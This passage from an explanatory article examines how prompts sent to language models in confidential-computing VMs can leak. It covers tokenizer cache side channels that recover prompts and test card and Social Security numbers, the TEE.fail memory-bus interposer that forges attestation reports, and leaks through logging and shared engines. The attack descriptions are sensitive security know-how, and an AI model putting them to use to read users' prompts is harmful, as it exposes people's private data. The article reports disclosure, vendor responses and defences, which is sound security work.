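| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly, of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Complete credit card details recovered from invented personal profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security numbers recovered from the same profiles | 90.8% | 99.8% |

A user would hardly notice the attack, since tokenizing a prompt took an average of 62 milliseconds for Llama and 346 for Gemma while the host monitored it. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary but not its weights, so a company that secretly fine-tunes an open model is still vulnerable.

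The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The VM had a single processor core, handled one prompt at a time and ran the whole model on the processor. Hornetz and colleagues argue convincingly that moving the model to a GPU would make no difference, because tokenization would stay on the processor, but they did not test this. A large engine that tokenizes many users' prompts at once would probably produce a record that is harder to interpret. The attacker would also have to adapt the method to the table that engine uses.

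### Who should fix the tokenizer

Hornetz and colleagues tested a defence that makes every lookup look the same, using a "data-oblivious" table with the Llama 3.2 vocabulary. Each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long as in an ordinary table, but still only microseconds, which is short compared with the time the model needs to reply. Leaving out tokens longer than 32 bytes makes the table smaller. This removes 3,976 vocabulary entries, which made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text.

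A program inside the VM could also watch for an unusual number of page faults, the interruptions the attack causes. Intel could let customers turn off page blocking for VMs that do not need it, or change its processors so that the host's accesses no longer reveal what the VM has cached.

In its public reply, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel puts the responsibility on software. It describes the signals as "architecturally permitted observation" and says developers can prevent the attack by following its guidance on side channels. In its own *TDXRay* (2026), AMD classes the techniques as known behaviour outside the threat model of SEV-SNP and says the work reveals no new flaw in its products. It also advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

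The advice is correct, but tokenizers normally work by looking up secret text in a table. Someone who rents an encrypted VM and installs a popular engine may reasonably think that the prompts are hidden from the host, but neither the chip maker nor the engine's developers have promised to protect them from this attack. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues reported the attack to Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A customer could ask whether the provider has changed its tokenizer since then.

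TDX itself can also have ordinary flaws. Google says that earlier reviews by Google, Microsoft and Intel found several vulnerabilities in it, including in the TDX Module. In August 2026, Intel disclosed a flaw that might let an attacker who controls the hypervisor access protected data, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-31356* (2026). The attack is complex, and Intel's entry does not mention language models. When customers verify a report, they need to check for recent firmware as well as the right engine.

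### Listening on the memory bus

Someone who can open the server can also record the data passing between its processor and memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, summarize one such attack, TEE.fail, which they made public in October 2025. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a DDR5 memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

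The recorded data is encrypted, but server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data. An attacker who knows what a program writes at some moments can build a dictionary of the encrypted values and recognize them when they appear again. Chuang and colleagues used this to steal the key used to authenticate an Intel processor's attestation reports, on a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted.

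With that key, they could sign a false report for any computer. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different machine as if it came from their own. They then ran a language model chat application without any protection, and it still passed both checks. A user's app would encrypt a prompt to such a machine, and the operator could read it. This is worse than a leak on one server, because the attacker needs physical access only to the machine that supplies the key and can then present other machines as genuine.

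Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) treat physical attacks of this kind as out of scope, and AMD plans no fix. Intel told the researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. Intel (2025) advises users to check how well a platform is physically protected, and says that owners can use platforms' certificates to identify the ones they control.

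Some services that depend on attestation have begun to check that a machine is in a known cloud or to accept only particular processors. This should stop a stranger from joining a network with a forged report, but it makes users rely again on the cloud's physical security, which attestation was partly meant to avoid. The danger is greatest in marketplaces where anyone can offer a GPU from home, and much lower in a large data centre where few people can open a server unobserved.

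### Leaks inside the protected machine

Confidential computing encrypts a VM but, as NVIDIA warns, does not protect against flaws in the software running inside it. The bug that mixed customers' data on Cloudflare Workers AI would have done the same in an encrypted VM, because the inference engine had legitimate access to every memory page it read. Users who share an engine can also still test guesses about each other's prompts against its prompt cache, unless the engine keeps their prompts separate.

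Logging can expose prompts without any attack. If the engine writes prompts to an unencrypted disk or sends them to an outside monitoring service, the operator can read them. NVIDIA's reference design keeps temporary container data inside the protected environment and blocks unauthorized commands from the host, such as opening a shell in a container. But settings that Kubernetes passes to the container remain untrusted unless the customer seals them. If an engine takes its logging level from such a setting, a dishonest host might be able to turn on prompt logging without changing the measured software.

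A careful operator would include the logging settings in what it attests and limit where the VM can send data. Users need to see those settings and limits as well as the engine's name and version. They should also ask whether each customer has a separate VM, which removes most of the danger from shared engines but requires a GPU for each customer.

### Computing on prompts that stay encrypted

Cryptographic inference does not require trust in the server's hardware. In homomorphic encryption, the server computes on encrypted data without the key. In secure multiparty computation, several servers each receive a random-looking share of the prompt and compute together, and none learns the text unless they collude. Both methods are far slower than confidential computing. In 2023, Dong and colleagues reported that Puma, a system with three servers, took about five minutes to produce one token with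 the seven-billion-parameter model LLaMA 7B, so a 200-token reply would take almost 17 hours. Researchers have since developed faster methods, but Puma would have to be about 30,000 times faster to produce 100 tokens a second, the rate of one ordinary computer in the cache attacks by Gao and colleagues. Cryptographic inference is more practical for small models and for single decisions where the user can wait, such as classifying a short message.
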